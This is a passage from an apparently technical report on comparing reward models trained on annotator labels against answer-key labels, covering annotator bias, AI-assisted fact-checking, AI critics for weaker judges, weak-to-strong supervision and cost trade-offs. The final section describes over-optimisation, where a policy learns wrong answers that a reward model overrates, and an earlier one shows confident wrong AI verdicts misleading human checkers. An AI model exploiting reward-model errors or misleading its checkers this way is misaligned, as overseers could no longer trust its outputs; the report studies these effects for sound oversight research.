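The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B above A. No set of scores could match all three results. If A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 1.0, then A should lead C by 1.2, but the observed lead is only 0.2. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 55 + 55 = 110 times, while B wins 45 + 73 = 118 times. B beats C more often than A does because annotators easily see what is wrong with C when it appears next to B and mostly miss it next to A.

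More labels don't help, because these percentages are already what unlimited data would show. This exact triangle can't occur in a data set that only pairs right answers with wrong ones, since two of any three answers would be equally correct. But a similar misranking can occur with four answers. Suppose annotators compare each of two right answers with each of two wrong ones, and the error is easy to see in only one of the four pairs. For small log-odds, the same kind of calculation shows that the fit ranks a wrong answer above a right one if that pair's log-odds are more than five times those of the others.

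#### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing did not train a language reward model but did check whether real comparisons contain inconsistencies of this kind, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairings of 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds could not come from any set of scores, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could differences in what the models are good at, because the votes pool many prompts and people.

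Choices alone can't show whether a split comes from a near-tie or a hidden error, so Xing suggests recording how long people take. In an older perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore indicated the size of the difference, while single choices hardly did. With text, a quick and even split might point to an error that annotators overlooked, and a slow one to a real near-tie. The bar experiment can't confirm this because it contained no hidden errors.

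### People checking facts

Annotators usually give one overall judgement of an answer's facts, tone, clarity and everything else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo compared such ratings of language models' answers with separate reports of specific errors. The ratings reflected most kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual ones. An assertive tone also made people report fewer factual errors than there were, which in Xing's model would be a default in favour of confident answers. The study did not train reward models on the ratings.

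Asking people directly whether a statement is true avoids part of this problem. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how well people do this with and without help from AI. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked 475 online workers to research whether each sentence was accurate. An AI system trained for the task also checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, collecting quotations and giving a verdict. Its label was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict.

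| Source of the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of people deciding where its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues measured only label accuracy and trained no reward model. Their reference labels came from more careful human raters, so some of the workers' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the reference. The workers also judged single sentences, so an experimenter would need a rule for combining their judgments into preference pairs, and that rule could reward padding, as described earlier.

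Majority voting helped less than it would have if people's mistakes were independent. If five people each have a 75% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is correct about 90% of the time. Here, majority votes over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence were correct 80.6% of the time, so the same sentences must have misled many people. A comparison run that simulates crowd workers by flipping 25% of labels at random and then taking majority votes would make the workers look far better than they are.

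#### When help from AI does harm

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote of people was correct 71.3% of the time, and the AI was correct 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues then divided workers into ten groups and gave nine of them different kinds of help from the AI. Search results and quotations selected by the AI, shown without a verdict or reasoning, were the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. People who saw them were right 73.3% of the time.

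When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw it with the AI's reasoning were 84–86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Wrong verdicts shown with the AI's confidence also misled people. Wrong verdicts shown alone did not lower accuracy significantly, but this does not show that a bare verdict is safe. People who saw only the evidence were 79.3% accurate when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for people without help.

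This over-reliance matters more for a reward model than the overall accuracy suggests, because people who see the same wrong AI verdict tend to make the same mistake. Adding more annotators doesn't average these errors out, and the reward model learns them from nominally human labels.

The two-point gain from showing evidence, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may partly be due to practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked in a later round and many of them could have taken part before. In an even later round, individual workers without help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3%. In that round, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made people significantly less accurate. Experimenters comparing annotation pipelines should therefore collect the labels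 at the same time, from people with similar experience.

Better help for the human raters could raise the combined accuracy to at most about 93.5%, which is the total if people had judged all 280 difficult sentences perfectly. The AI was confidently wrong about the other 6.5% of sentences. It reached the same wrong verdict in most of its attempts, so running it more times would not remove these mistakes.

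### AI judges with a critic

AI judges can also get help from another AI. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the version called consultancy, the judge reads only that argument, while in debate the strong model also plays a critic that may agree or disagree with the solution. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

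The critic helped in three of the five model combinations. The last two columns show how often the judge checked for itself before reaching a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
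| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic improves the labels under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment covers only five combinations, and neither condition held in the two that failed, so it can't show what happens when only one is missing. The gain also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions for the judge, the first combination gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

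Where the critic helped, it mostly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own solution did not produce the same gain, so the gain did not come from the extra computing power.

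In the three successful combinations, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. Using the critic's verdict directly as the label would have worked about as well and cost less. A judge is still useful if the developer can't trust the critic to be honest, but this experiment didn't include dishonest critics. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions. Judges who follow the critic can repeat these errors, which, like the confident mistakes of the fact-checking AI, would not average out in training.

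In the study by Jain and colleagues, people given two opposing AI arguments were about as accurate as people without help. The AI had to argue for both verdicts, whatever the evidence. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree, so the judge could learn something from its disagreement.

Elasky and colleagues measured only label accuracy and did not train a reward model or a policy (a later section covers policies trained with debate). To use such labels in a comparison run, the experimenter would pair a solution the judge approved with one it rejected. If the judge approves both solutions, it provides no preference, even when one is wrong according to the answer key. The experimenter should therefore record how many pairs each source leaves unlabelled, because a source that labels only the easy pairs will look more accurate than it is.

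## Measuring how far an annotation pipeline falls short of the ceiling

An annotation pipeline's shortfall is the difference in accuracy between a reward model trained on its labels and one trained on oracle labels. The experimenter has to measure this difference directly, because it depends on the pattern of the pipeline's mistakes as well as their rate.

### What has to match

The comparison measures the effect of the labels only if the runs are otherwise identical, including in the pairs they use. Annotators skip some pairs, while the answer key provides a label for every pair with one right and one wrong answer. If the experimenter drops the skipped pairs from the oracle run, the difference between the runs reflects only the wrong labels, which makes annotators who label only easy pairs look better than they are. If she keeps them, the difference also includes the effect of the missing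 labels.

The runs also need the same number of labels, in the same form. If the pipeline supplies probabilities ("70% sure that A is better") and the oracle run gets only choices, the pipeline's labels may carry extra information about how close each pair is.

Both runs start from the same base model, but giving them identical training settings can be unfair. Long training on noisy labels can teach the model the labelers' mistakes, so settings tuned on oracle labels may work poorly for every other run. A fairer method is to try the same number of settings for each run, perhaps eight, and pick the best by accuracy on held-out labels from that run's own source. Picking by the answer key would give the pipeline run information that a developer without a key wouldn't have.

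Finally, both models take the same test, on prompts that neither saw in training.

### Why the answer key scores every run

Developers often test a reward model on held-out labels from the source that supplied its training labels. This measures agreement with the annotators, which can differ greatly from accuracy. Take a reward model that is right on 85% of pairs, and test labels of which a random 25% are wrong. The formula for a faulty answer key applies here too:

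0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675

Suppose a reward model picks the better response 85% of the time, and its test labels are wrong 25% of the time, independently of the model's errors. The model scores 67.5% on those labels, and even a perfect model would score only 75%. On test labels from experts who err 5% of the time, the same model would score 81.5%. Anyone comparing the two scores would think the experts had improved the model by 14 points.

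Agreement can also overstate a model's accuracy. If crowd workers get 25% of pairs wrong because they favour long answers, a model that has learned the same bias could agree with nearly all of their labels and still be right only 75% of the time. A ranking by agreement would place it above the model that is right 85% of the time.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found signs that large language models copy errors when trained on labels from much smaller ones. In many cases, the large model agreed with the small one noticeably more often than the small one was right. On questions with two possible answers, that can't happen if the models' mistakes are unrelated, so the large model must have copied some of the small one's errors. Larger models copied fewer of them.

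### The share of the gap recovered

A loss of 9 points means more when the ceiling is 10 points above the cheapest alternative than when it is 40 points above. Gap recovered puts the loss on a common scale:

gap recovered = (pipeline − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In a hypothetical example, a baseline reward model trained on labels from a small AI judge has an accuracy of 62%, the pipeline run scores 71%, and the oracle run scores 80%. The pipeline recovers (71 − 62) / (80 − 62) = 50% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. It loses the other 9 points to annotation errors. Even with perfect labels, 20 points of error would remain, for reasons such as missing knowledge or too little data.

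The share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a coin flip's 50%, the same pipeline recovers 70% of the gap. The 9 points lost are the same whatever the baseline, so the experimenter should report them next to the share.

Random errors in the test labels cancel out of the ratio. If a random 25% of the labels are wrong, the three scores become 56%, 60.5% and 65%. The points lost fall from 9 to 4.5, but the share of the gap recovered is still 4.5/9 = 50%. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because they favour whichever model makes the same errors.

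#### The measure's origin

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure as "performance gap recovered". They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people. Their baseline was the small model's accuracy, and their ceiling was the accuracy of a large model trained on the true labels. In place of an annotation pipeline, they used the same large model trained on the small model's labels.

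On 22 language benchmarks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On the comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. This step also improved models trained on the true labels, so Burns and colleagues applied it to the ceiling model too. The gain would have looked larger against the old, lower ceiling.

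They also tried stopping each run when its accuracy on the true labels peaked. This added about 5 points on its own and brought the share to 30–40% when combined with the extra training. They called stopping this way cheating because it uses the labels that the weak supervisor is supposed to replace.

The "true" labels in the ChatGPT data were human preferences. The ceiling there was a model trained on ordinary human labels, so these results don't show how far human labels fall short of an answer key.

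### How uncertain the gap is

With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 71% has a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000), or 1.43 points. For an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.26 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.43² + 1.26²) = 1.91 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the points lost would be 9 ± 3.7.

In practice, two models with the same base find many of the same pairs hard. A paired test takes advantage of this by counting how often the models are right or wrong together:

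| | Pipeline run right | Pipeline run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle run right | 670 | 130 |
| Oracle run wrong | 40 | 160 |

Only the 170 pairs on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Its standard error is √(170 − 90²/1,000) / 1,000, or 1.27 points, and the interval narrows to ±2.5 points.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but the PPE recipe takes five from each prompt. If the difference between the models has a correlation of 0.3 across pairs from the same prompt, its variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which widens the interval back to ±3.7. Taking one pair from each of 1,000 prompts would avoid the problem.

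Training also adds randomness, through the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. If accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of single runs has a further uncertainty of about ±2.8 points, for a total of ±4.6. Averaging five seeds on each side of the comparison cuts the further uncertainty to ±1.2 and the total to ±3.9. A larger test set would not reduce this part of the error. One point may be optimistic, since the outcome-trained model of Zhao and colleagues varied by 4.6 points between runs on its harder test.

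The ratio is less certain than the difference because all three accuracies in it are estimates. With 1,000 pairs, and if the three models' mistakes are unrelated, the 50% in the example has an interval of about ±19 percentage points. If the baseline were 78%, the pipeline 79% and the ceiling 80%, the ratio would again be 50%, but its interval would be roughly ±155 points. Even that interval would be unreliable, because the data would be compatible with a ceiling no higher than the baseline, in which case the ratio has no sensible meaning.

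A simple way to get an interval for the ratio is to resample the test prompts, with all their pairs, a few thousand times and recompute the ratio each time. If the denominator often comes out near zero or negative, the experimenter should report only the points.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

A developer with an answer key for every training question would use the key instead of hiring annotators. The gap is therefore useful mainly as an estimate for questions without a key. This makes it important to know whether a gap measured on one data set holds on another.

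Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with six public preference data sets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of a data set with its original labels, used it to relabel the other half, and trained a larger reward model on the relabeled half. The small and large models were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, or Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each large model on held-out pairs from its own data set and on the two other data sets in the same category. The ceiling for each test was a large model trained on the original labels of the data set used for that test.

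When the test data come from a different data set than the training data, that difference causes part of the gap to this ceiling, which would exist even if the original labels had been used in training. Le and colleagues measured this transfer loss with a third large model, trained on the original labels of the training data set. The rest of the gap is due to the weak labels.

In one case, a Llama model trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model scored 61.0% when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels and 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Of the 18.2-point gap between the first and last scores, transfer between datasets accounts for 11.7 points and the weak labels for 6.6 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). On HelpSteer3's own test, the weak labels lowered the score by only 3.6 points.

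The table gives the average gaps in points.

| Training method | Gap on the same data set | Gap on other data sets | Due to transfer | Due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM (the large model writes reasons, the small one picks the label) | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
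| ANCHOR (keeps the large model's internal activations close to their original values) | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

ANCHOR, the method Le and colleagues propose, came closest to the ceiling and slightly exceeded it on the same data set. The average is −0.11, but results range from 3.2 points below the ceiling for Qwen on HelpSteer3 to 2.5 points above it for Qwen on Anthropic Helpful.

All four methods share one ceiling, so the ceiling model cannot have had each method's improvements. If ANCHOR would also have helped a model trained on the original labels, a matched ceiling would be higher and ANCHOR's gap would be larger. Its small gap therefore does not show that the weak labels were nearly as good as the original ones. Plain training gives a fairer estimate of the loss from using weak labels, at about one point, though even that comparison is imperfect because the weak labels were probabilities.

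The "gold" labels in this study are the data sets' own preferences, some from people and some from GPT-4, so some of the transfer loss may be disagreement about what makes an answer good. Oracle labels that applied one standard to every data set would remove that part of the loss, but the data sets would still differ in subject and style. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

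The study also includes a case where the ratio has a very small denominator. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the small Qwen model scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%, a difference of 0.08 points, or one of the 1,222 test pairs. ANCHOR scored 90.18%, so it counts as recovering about 2,700% of the gap. For this reason, Le and colleagues report the plain difference in accuracy beside the ratio.

### Gold, human and AI labels for the same tasks

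*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of labels on tasks where the truth was mostly known. It mainly studied Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a language model labels its own training data without human help. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. It starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if it improves the whole set.

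The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on three kinds of labels. GPT-4o's label for each example is the majority answer from its ten attempts.

| Task | Gold labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

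Training on GPT-4o's labels instead of gold labels lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the maths problems and 10.1 on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. GPT-4o's labels thus recovered 89% and 76% of the gap between a coin flip and gold labels. ICM's labels lowered accuracy by about one point on each task. TruthfulQA had 1,000 test examples, so a loss of three points would also be compatible with that result. When the paper says ICM "matches gold labels", it means that the test could not detect a difference. Two of these tasks involve judging single answers instead of pairs, and the gold labels for the maths solutions rely partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's check of the reasoning.

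Wen and colleagues used Alpaca, a set of paired answers in which one person had labelled each training pair for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the test, they took the majority opinion of four people as the truth, so the ceiling is still human opinion. Training on the single labels gave an accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o's labels and 68.0% for ICM's. Wen and colleagues claim in the abstract that ICM matches gold labels on this task too. If so, the ceiling was near 68%, and the single human labels fell short of it by two or three points.

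The shortfall is much larger for the blog posts. Five people labelled 48 training examples and got only 53.8% right. If their mistakes were random, the 48 labels would together be worth little more than a quarter of one correct label, by the formula for flipped labels. A model prompted with their labels scored well below the 80% achieved with gold labels. However, few annotators would do well at guessing a stranger's sex from a blog post, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that people are good at.

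Wen and colleagues also flipped correct labels at random until they were as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did substantially worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task and so disrupt it less. In the simulated biased teacher discussed earlier, systematic mistakes did more harm than random ones because more data could not remove them. Whether random or systematic mistakes do more damage depends on the amount of data and on what the mistakes have in common, and the experimenter can only find out by training on the labels.

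A larger test compared two reward models trained from Claude 4 Sonnet, one on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs and one on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Each was then used to train an assistant. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants about the same average score, but the average hides differences between subjects. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, where the human labels may have been better. Because the comparison has no gold-label run, it can't show how far either set of labels fell short of the ceiling.

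### What to spend money on

In the invented example, annotation costs 9 points and everything else costs 20. Better labels could gain at most 9, but that alone doesn't settle the budget, because the cheapest 9 points might still be the ones lost to annotation. Training both models again on half of the prompts makes the choice clearer:

| Pipeline run, half → all prompts | Oracle run, half → all prompts | Likely best purchase |
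|---|---|---|
| 71% → 71% | 80% → 80% | Better labels |
| 66% → 71% | 75% → 80% | More prompts, labelled by the same pipeline |
| 79% → 79% | 80% → 80% | A better base model, or missing evidence added to its input |

The control run described earlier, trained on oracle labels flipped at random at the annotators' error rate, also shows whether extra labels could make up for the annotators' mistakes. If this model scores 77%, random mistakes at that rate lower the score by 3 points, which more labels could recover. The annotators' actual mistakes lower it by another 6 because of which pairs they got wrong. Recovering those 6 points takes better annotators, clearer instructions or a correction for the bias.

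When mistakes are random, the developer can compare prices using the information per label calculated earlier for weak preferences. A label from a source with a 10% error rate is worth up to 64/25 = 2.56 times as much as one from a source with a 25% error rate. If crowd workers charge $0.50 per label, the developer should pay at most $1.28 for the better label. This limit doesn't apply when mistakes are systematic, because no number of crowd labels would give the same result as the better labels.

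Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the data that the same budget buys from people and from AI. For helpfulness, they estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a pair generated and labelled by AI costs about one cent. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and had an AI judge compare the models' answers with reference answers.

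Models trained on AI data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 barely improved up to $1,000, which buys 769 human-labelled pairs. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, two of the three overtook the best result from AI data, so the plateau for those two came from the AI data and not the base model. On summarisation, models trained on human data never caught up with those trained on AI data.

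Human preference data did not always improve models. Those trained on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, ended up worse than untrained ones. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and AI data generally produced worse results than spending it all on the better source.

These results are only indirect evidence about annotation error. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies without a separate reward model and had no gold-label run. Their policies also learned to imitate the preferred answers before learning from the comparisons, so the results reflect both the quality of the labels and the quality of the writing. The AI judge may favour AI-written text, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

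### What to report

This checklist uses the invented example, with further details made up to complete it.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Label source | Crowd workers, one choice per pair, no AI help |
| Training pairs | 20,000 pairs from 4,000 prompts; 400 skipped pairs dropped from every run |
| Base model and tuning | Same 8-billion-parameter model; eight settings tried per run, chosen on held-out labels from the run's own source |
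| Answer key | Final answers only; 3 errors in 200 test pairs checked by hand |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs from 200 new prompts, with answers from the intended policy |
| Baseline | Same model trained on a small AI judge's labels |
| Accuracy by the key | Baseline 62%, pipeline 71%, oracle 80%; five seeds each |
| Points lost to annotation | 9 ± 3.9, allowing for shared prompts and seeds |
| Gap recovered | 50%, with an interval from resampling prompts |
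| Conflict pairs | Pipeline 58%, oracle 74% |
| Breakdown | The same figures for each subject and for a test set from another source |
| Cost | Price per label, and accuracy with half of the prompts |

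## When the oracle run is not an upper bound

A script computes oracle labels from an answer key, so if the key is right, no labels can be more accurate about correctness. Other labels might still train a better reward model or lead to a better policy. A reward model learns from a limited number of pairs, so it may learn more from labels that contain more than a verdict. The policy then writes answers unlike any the reward model saw in training, and people judge those answers on more than correctness.

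A model can score above the ceiling for several reasons. The small negative gap that Le and colleagues reported probably came from a training method that wasn't used on the ceiling model. Other cases show more about what perfect labels leave out.

### Tasks on which people beat the oracle

In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, human labels led to better performance than oracle labels on Ant and Enduro. Christiano and colleagues attribute both results to reward shaping, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself.

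Ant is a simulated robot that has to learn to walk. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, which helped. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that helped less. The contractors were therefore applying a slightly different standard from the oracle's, so their better result doesn't mean that they judged the same thing more accurately.

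In Enduro, the player scores by passing other cars, and a random policy rarely passes any. If the player passes no car in either of two short clips, the oracle records a tie. But people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The policy trained on their labels beat one trained directly on the game's score, and did about as well as DQN, a different learning algorithm.

Robot policies trained with 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, so even the true reward was not an upper bound for the oracle. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high score.

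These results call for some caution because human labels beat oracle labels on only two of fifteen tasks, each time in a single run. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

Something similar to Enduro could happen with text. Suppose a policy solves a hard maths problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that none is correct. The key would then mark them all wrong, so it couldn't be used to rank them, and the PPE recipe would discard the problem. A teacher could still prefer an attempt that uses the right method but makes a mistake in the last line, and the policy could improve from that preference.

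### What graded labels add

Ranking answers provides more information than marking each one right or wrong. If one of five answers is correct, the answer key produces four preference pairs, while an annotator who can rank all five produces ten. If all five are wrong, the key produces none, but the ranking still produces ten. The extra pairs can teach the reward model which mistakes are closer to a correct answer, though they don't directly help it tell right from wrong.

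A graded label can also express a probability. Take the earlier group of pairs that look the same to the reward model, in which answer A is correct 70% of the time. The model has to estimate the 70% from a mixture of oracle labels. With N labels, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / N)

so getting it down to five percentage points takes 84 labels. A single label of "70% likely to be A" gives the same information at once. Both kinds of label lead to the same best score difference, so the advantage disappears with unlimited data. With few pairs, though, a reward model trained on good probabilities could beat one trained on oracle labels, even though every oracle label is correct.

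This works only if the annotator is uncertain about the same things as the reward model. An expert who knows the answer would write "100%", which adds nothing to the oracle label.

More detailed labels don't always produce better models, either. Christiano and colleagues replaced the oracle's comparisons with the exact total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, the comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

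If a pipeline that supplies rankings or probabilities beats the oracle run, the experimenter can convert that pipeline's labels into plain choices and retrain. If the advantage disappears, it came from the form of the labels.

### Predicted rewards that beat true ones

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports several scores above those of a fully labelled run. The experiment is only an analogy for an oracle-labelled reward model, because it trained policies directly on rewards for correct answers, without preference pairs. The fully labelled run received the true reward on every question. A second run used true rewards for 20% of the questions and ignored the rest. The MemReward run used the same 20% and predicted the other rewards with a graph neural network, which linked each new question to similar ones with known rewards.

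The table shows the averages and the clearest cases in which MemReward outperformed the oracle run. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

| Model and test | True rewards on 20% only | MemReward | True rewards on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K (school maths) | 77.11% | 88.67% | 86.44% |
| 1.5B, GSM-Symbolic (reworded school maths) | 62.89% | 77.78% | 75.33% |
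| 1.5B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 20.00% | 23.33% | 15.00% |
| 3B, MATH (competition maths) | 54.67% | 61.11% | 60.44% |
| 1.5B, average of ten tests | 62.72% | 68.10% | 70.47% |
| 3B, average of ten tests | 75.67% | 77.02% | 79.12% |

Luo and colleagues call the fully labelled run a reference, not an upper bound for each test. Each policy learned maths, general questions and programming together, and improving one can make another worse. The predicted rewards were most reliable in maths and least in programming, and they think this made training concentrate on maths.

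To test the explanation, they raised the share of true rewards to 70% for general questions and programming but left maths at 20%. The smaller model's maths score fell from 72.45% to 70.44%, below the fully labelled run's 71.63%, while the other two scores rose. This fits a trade-off between subjects, but the average score varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a two-point fall is not strong evidence.

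The GPQA result probably means little. Both runs scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. All the reported GPQA scores are multiples of one-sixtieth, so MemReward's lead may amount to five questions.

The experiment is a poor way to measure how much accurate labels help, because most of MemReward's gain did not depend on its predicted rewards being right. In a further test, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped half of those rewards, which turns them into coin tosses. The smaller model's average fell by only about one point, to 67.09%. That still beat the run that ignored the unlabelled questions by 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for MemReward without the flips. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the remaining true rewards and a training method that compares eight attempts at each question.

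### When correctness is the wrong target

Suppose a patient asks what dose of a medicine to take, and two answers give the same correct number. One also explains when to take it and what to do after a missed dose. The other scolds the patient for not reading the packet. As with the two correct answers about Paris, the key marks both as correct, so its labels don't train a reward model to score the helpful one higher. The model could even score the scolding one higher if blunt answers happened to be correct more often in its training data.

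Whether an oracle makes sense depends on why the annotators' judgements matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- Under extension, they apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If an annotator and a designer disagree, the designer can simply overrule the annotator.
- Under evidence, their judgements help to establish something that doesn't depend on the designers. This may be a fact, such as the right dose, or a community's view of what is offensive.
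- Under authority, they decide what the system should do as representatives of the public. Their choice counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches some independent standard.

The distinction shows what an oracle would have to know in each case. The questions and roles in the table are Coyne's. Coyne does not discuss oracle runs, so the last column is this report's inference about what those questions and roles imply for oracle labels.

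| Question | Recommended role | What could provide an oracle label |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | An answer key |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community standards | A good survey of the community |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence | The designers' own choice |
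| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Nothing, because the representatives' decision settles the matter |

Only the dose has an oracle label in this report's sense. A survey could measure offensiveness accurately, but the label would be a percentage. If 60% of people find a sentence offensive, the fact to learn is that percentage, and labeling the sentence "offensive" discards the disagreement. When annotators have the authority to decide the answer, even the idea of annotation error mostly stops applying, because a different panel might decide differently and there is no answer key to check either decision against.

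The election example shows that having an answer key isn't enough. The key contains the winner's name, so a script would rate an answer that gives the name above a refusal. Oracle labelling would then determine whether the model should answer at all, which Coyne thinks calls for democratic input. That view is disputable, since a vote could produce a model that withholds a plain fact, but the answer key can't settle what the model ought to do.

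One reply is that a ceiling for correctness is still useful for the part of quality it covers. A medical chatbot that gives wrong doses is dangerous even if it sounds kind. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities, each with suitable annotators and instructions. In such a pipeline, an oracle run can measure how much annotator error hurts performance on factual questions, and the developer can judge tone by other means.

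The reply is weaker when annotators give one overall judgement. An annotator may choose a clear explanation with a small slip over a correct one that nobody could follow. The key counts this as a mistake, even though the annotator may have followed the instructions. In the earlier example, some of the 9 points lost to annotation could come from deliberate trade-offs like this. To find out, the experimenter can ask some annotators separately which answer in each pair they prefer and which is more accurate. Someone still has to decide how much accuracy should count against clarity or tone, because oracle labels don't determine that. Coyne leaves the question open.

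### Over-optimisation

Even if only correctness matters, a policy optimised against a reward model trained on perfect labels can learn to write wrong answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the score improves the answers at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, with the large gold reward model described earlier. Because the gold model had supplied the labels, they could optimise answers against a smaller reward model and check what the gold model thought of the result. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The smaller model's score kept rising as n grew, but the gold score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. It followed the curve

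gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from the policy's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β means that the reward model's errors lower it more as optimisation continues. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

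The labels in this experiment were oracle labels by the gold model's standard, so annotator error can't explain the decline. The smaller reward models only approximated that standard, and optimisation favoured outputs where the approximation was wrong.

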